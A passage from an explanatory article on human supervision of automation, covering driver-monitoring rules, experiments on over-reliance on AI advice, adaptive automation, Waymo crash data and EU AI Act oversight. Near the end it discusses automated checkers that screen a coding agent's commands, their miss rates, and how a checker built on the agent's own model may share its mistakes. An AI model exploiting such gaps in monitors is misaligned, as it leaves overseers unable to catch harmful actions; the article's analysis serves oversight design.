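The emergency response therefore begins within 18 seconds of the driver looking away, about half the time IIHS allows. Even so, a car at 110 km/h covers 153 metres before the first warning is required. In the Gothenburg test, the obstacle came back into view only three seconds before the collision. Rules like these can stop long distractions, such as watching a film, but not a brief glance away at the wrong moment.

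Drivers might also find ways around them. A look at the road counts if it lasts at least 0.2 seconds, so a driver could in theory look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this without a warning, with their eyes off the road 96% of the time. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances but lets them choose how.

UNECE also acknowledges that the monitoring system cannot directly assess whether a driver is thinking about the road. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, makes this its main objection in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) to newer rules that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The rules also let the car overtake without asking the driver first, though drivers must keep their hands on the wheel when this happens outside motorways. Evidence for the objection comes from the Gothenburg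 drivers who hit an obstacle while looking at it, since a camera would have classed them as attentive at that moment.

A UN committee adopted these changes in June 2026, according to UNECE's *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). UNECE's *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that delegates from China and Norway had asked for evidence that the earlier rules were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each round of changes added new uses and wasn't meant to correct safety problems. The answer was odd because a good safety record under the old rules would have been the best argument for relaxing them.

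The EU builds the UN rules into its system for approving cars, so it can block a poor design before anyone buys it, but it has no central agency that monitors crashes involving assisted driving. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and no equivalent approval rule covers Level 2. NHTSA acts mainly once cars are on the road, through mandatory crash reports, investigations and recalls. This approach can reveal how a system fails in real driving.

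China will have a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems from 1 January 2027. It covers data recording, how the car communicates with its driver, and user training, according to Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026). The standard could affect many drivers, since Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reports that 70% of new passenger cars sold there in 2026 had such a system.

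### Leaving the driver something to do

Designers can also leave the driver enough of the task to stay involved, as ACC does by leaving them to steer. Shared control is a compromise in which the car and the driver steer together. IIHS favours it because a system that switches off whenever the driver turns the wheel discourages drivers from steering at all.

Touching the wheel is not enough, though, since drivers in the Gothenburg test who had to keep their hands on it responded no earlier than the others. If shared control helps, it is probably because steering well requires the driver to look ahead, but a car that requires this attention also saves the driver less effort.

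In 2025 Bai and Feng examined asking drivers questions related to driving, such as whether the lane to the left is clear. A driver can't find the answer by nudging the wheel, so the question tests something closer to attention than a steering sensor does. But answering also adds to the driver's mental load, and a question about the left lane could draw attention away from a stopped car ahead.

### Advice after the user's own judgement

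A comparable approach for AI assistants is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, with three online experiments and 243 people in total. Participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI system that was correct on 92.5% of the pairs.

In the first experiment, people saw the AI's answer automatically for half the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half, which they did 26.5% of the time. Overall accuracy was about the same either way. People did better with automatic answers when the AI was right and slightly better having to ask when it was wrong, though the latter difference wasn't statistically significant.

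In the second experiment, everyone saw the AI's answer and could ask for its similarity score for the two faces. People who asked for the score were less likely to follow the AI, even when it was right. They had probably asked because they already doubted its answer.

In the third, people answered alone and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They could then change their minds. The table compares this with showing the AI's answer from the start.

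| Share of all decisions | AI's answer shown from the start | AI's answer shown only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Wrong although the AI was right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Wrong after seeing and accepting the AI's wrong answer | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Wrong in the same way as the AI, without seeing its answer | – | 1.9% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce over-reliance but also leads people to reject more correct advice. In the third experiment, this is true only of decisions where people saw the advice. The published figures imply that after a disagreement, people switched to the AI's answer about 59% of the time when it was right and 16% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore rejected correct advice fairly often but were good at telling it from wrong advice.

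The design couldn't help when the person and the AI made the same mistake, because then no advice appeared. This happened with about a quarter of the AI's errors. People's final answers contained 38% of the AI's errors under this design, compared with 28% when they saw its answer from the start. Selective advice therefore made people less likely to catch the AI's mistakes, even though they were less likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw one. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two designs.

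### Changing the advice itself

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants then saw advice from GPT-4o, a language model, and answered again. The study varied how the advice looked, and the advice was bad about as often as it was good.

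The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The first saw the model's advice unchanged, and the second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. The third saw highlighting on words the model had generated with low confidence. The fourth saw the model's reasoning without its final answer.

Making people follow less advice is easy, but it is useful only if they mostly stop following the bad advice. Bo and colleagues therefore calculated a ratio:

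appropriate reliance = share of helpful advice followed / share of harmful advice followed

Suppose people follow 80% of helpful advice and 40% of harmful advice, a ratio of 2. If a warning cuts these shares to 60% and 30%, over-reliance has fallen, but the ratio is still 2. People have become more suspicious without getting better at recognising errors.

The results mostly followed this pattern. On the logic questions, highlighting and withholding the answer both made people follow less of the wrong advice, but neither improved the ratio significantly. Only the reminder did (p = .04), and it had no such effect on the estimates. Withholding the answer also took people more time, and on the estimates it made them use less of the helpful advice by one measure.

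The evidence that the reminder worked is weak, because Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without adjusting for the chance that one would show an effect by luck. They also point out that people may learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer. Pay and immediate feedback made people reject more wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but ordinary users seldom get such feedback.

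People's accuracy on the logic questions rose from 36.0% to 46.1% after they saw the model's advice. It would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the model's, so a better design could raise accuracy much further.

### Automation that responds to distraction

A car could change what it does when the driver is distracted, instead of trying to prevent distraction. This is called adaptive automation. The car might take over, or it might switch its automation off to make the driver pay attention.

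Cabrall, Janssen and de Winter (2018), in *Adaptive automation*, compared these opposite responses by testing 31 people on a desktop driving simulator with an eye tracker. The car held 70 km/h on a road with no other traffic, so the driver only had to steer. Six times during each drive of almost six minutes, a beep signalled the driver to change a CD in a player beside the steering wheel, which meant looking away from the road.

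Everyone drove in three conditions, in varying order:

- In the manual condition, the driver always steered.
- In the backup condition, the driver steered until they had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and then the car took over. It gave control back after they had looked at the screen for a total of 4.5 seconds.
- In the forced condition, the car steered until the driver had looked away for 1.5 seconds, and then the driver had to steer. The car took over again once they had looked back for long enough.

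The table gives median results, apart from the first and last rows.

| | Manual | Backup | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the drive with automatic steering | 0% | 22% | 76% |
| Average distance from lane centre | 0.54 m | 0.33 m | 0.18 m |
| Average distance while the driver was steering | 0.55 m | 0.42 m | 0.71 m |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 2.49 m | 1.67 m | 3.14 m |
| Workload rating | 46.7% | 31.7% | 46.7% |
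| Drivers who preferred it | 8 | 22 | 1 |

The forced condition had the best average because the car steered most of the time, but it also had the largest deviations. A car two metres wide starts to leave the simulator's five-metre lane when it is 1.5 metres off centre. The typical driver therefore left the lane at least once in every condition, but strayed much further in the forced condition than in the backup condition.

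These results are a reason to be careful with lockouts, which also return control to someone who has just shown they aren't paying attention. Warning the driver or slowing the car before the handover reduces the danger. The experiment probably exaggerates the problem, though, because the simulated steering wheel didn't move while the car was steering. The car could swerve if the wheel was at the wrong angle when the driver took over.

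People in the forced condition also looked away from the road slightly more than in manual driving, even though they lost the automation when they did.

The backup condition also has a drawback, because drivers looked away more when they knew the car would take over. Cabrall and colleagues suggest that some may have liked it because it let them concentrate on the CDs. This did no harm in the simulator, where the automatic steering never failed and there was nothing to hit. On a real road, backup automation would have to operate safely without supervision for as long as the driver looked away, which a Level 2 system cannot do.

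Halin and colleagues found no effect of mental arithmetic on the use of ACC. They also argue for automation that adapts to the driver's state and the road. Their result supports this in one respect, because if drivers don't use ACC more when they are mentally busy, the car would have to offer any extra help itself. But the experiment didn't show that the extra help would make them safer. The car would also have to detect mental load, which is much harder than detecting that someone has turned towards a CD player.

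An AI assistant could adapt in a similar way, for instance by sending an action to a second reviewer when the user has approved each of the last 20 requests within a second. This design would need its own test, since some users may approve quickly because they know the commands well.

### Asking for fewer decisions

An assistant can also save its questions for important decisions. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single actions, possibly because they consider larger decisions more carefully. But a sound plan can still contain a harmful step. An agent with permission to "clean up old files" may delete the wrong ones, so the plan should list the files or the agent should ask again before it deletes anything.

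Making actions reversible reduces the harm when nobody notices an error at first. If an agent moves files to a bin for 30 days instead of deleting them, the user can notice the mistake a week later and still restore them. This uses some storage and works well for files, but not for payments or for emails that someone has already read. Driving offers few such opportunities, because nobody can undo a collision.

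Independent checks don't need the user's attention. Automatic emergency braking is the clearest example in cars. Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* reports that front crash prevention reduces front-to-rear collisions by 50%. However, emergency braking may use the same sensors as ACC and so miss the same obstacle.

An automated checker can review every command from a coding agent and ask the user only about suspicious ones. Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful, and the checker flags 89% of harmful commands and 1% of safe ones. Per 1,000 commands, the user then sees about 11 requests instead of 1,000. About one request in 12 concerns a harmful command, so the user has a much better reason to read each one.

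The checker still misses 11% of harmful commands. Requiring the user to approve every command as well would help little if they caught only 14% of the harmful ones, as the testers in Anthropic's study did. If the user's misses were independent of the checker's, the two together would still miss 9.5%. A second checker that works differently would probably help more, but one built on the same AI model as the agent might make the same mistakes as the agent.

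### Should the supervisor go?

All these designs keep a person in charge of the machine. Young and Stanton argue against this middle ground, in which the driver only supervises. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, the driver should stay fully involved, with help from the car, until the car can do the whole job, and then the car should do all of it.

The best evidence that a machine can do without a supervisor comes from Waymo's driverless taxis. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared the taxis' crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps at the time, so the researchers read each report to decide whether a reasonable person would have told the police about the crash.

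Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This rate was 68% lower, though given the sample size, the true difference could plausibly be between 60% and 75%. The cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, 91% less often per mile than human drivers.

The comparison has some limits. The taxis did not use motorways, where people do most of their driving with ACC. Almost half the taxis that crashed were empty, which helps explain why injuries were rarer. None of the crashes was fatal, but human drivers would average only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so that result shows very little. Teoh and colleagues also stress that the findings don't apply to other companies.

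IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) contrasts Waymo's taxis with Level 2 cars, whose drivers may stop paying attention or trust the system too much. The study is good evidence for removing the human supervisor from these taxis on the roads studied, but it doesn't show that a car designed for supervision would be safer without a supervisor.

There is also a good argument for the middle ground. In the earlier invented example, ACC alone would have been about 1,000 times as dangerous as a person driving manually. With a driver who missed only one in 1,000 of its failures, using ACC was as safe as manual driving and less tiring. With a driver who missed one in 100, it was ten times as dangerous. Following the cliff-edge principle would rightly keep the system from the second driver, but it would also keep it from the first, who would benefit from it.

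Someone also has to supervise a machine while its makers find out whether it is good enough. Waymo used trained staff for this, while carmakers and AI companies largely leave it to customers. The UN's first rules for driverless cars, from June 2026, require manufacturers to support their claims with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

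An AI assistant could meet a similar standard for a narrow task, such as sorting invoices, where a company can compare the assistant's errors with those of its staff. An assistant that accepts any request would find the standard much harder to meet, because no sample of past tasks covers everything users might ask for.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, keeps a human supervisor for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The level of oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

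The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse the output and stop the system safely. These abilities roughly match the decisions to engage, monitor and disengage.

Article 14 also mentions automation bias by name and says providers must enable supervisors to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone is a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. A provider could meet the requirement more convincingly by testing how many planted errors supervisors catch, but the article doesn't require such a test.

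When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police, migration and border authorities. In the face-matching experiment, people who saw the AI's answer from the start shared 28% of its errors. If two such people judged independently, about 8% of the errors would get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, because a pair of faces that misleads one person is likely to mislead another.

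Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules. It applies to a coding agent or chatbot only if someone uses it for a high-risk purpose. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and a year later for AI in products that already have EU safety rules. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.
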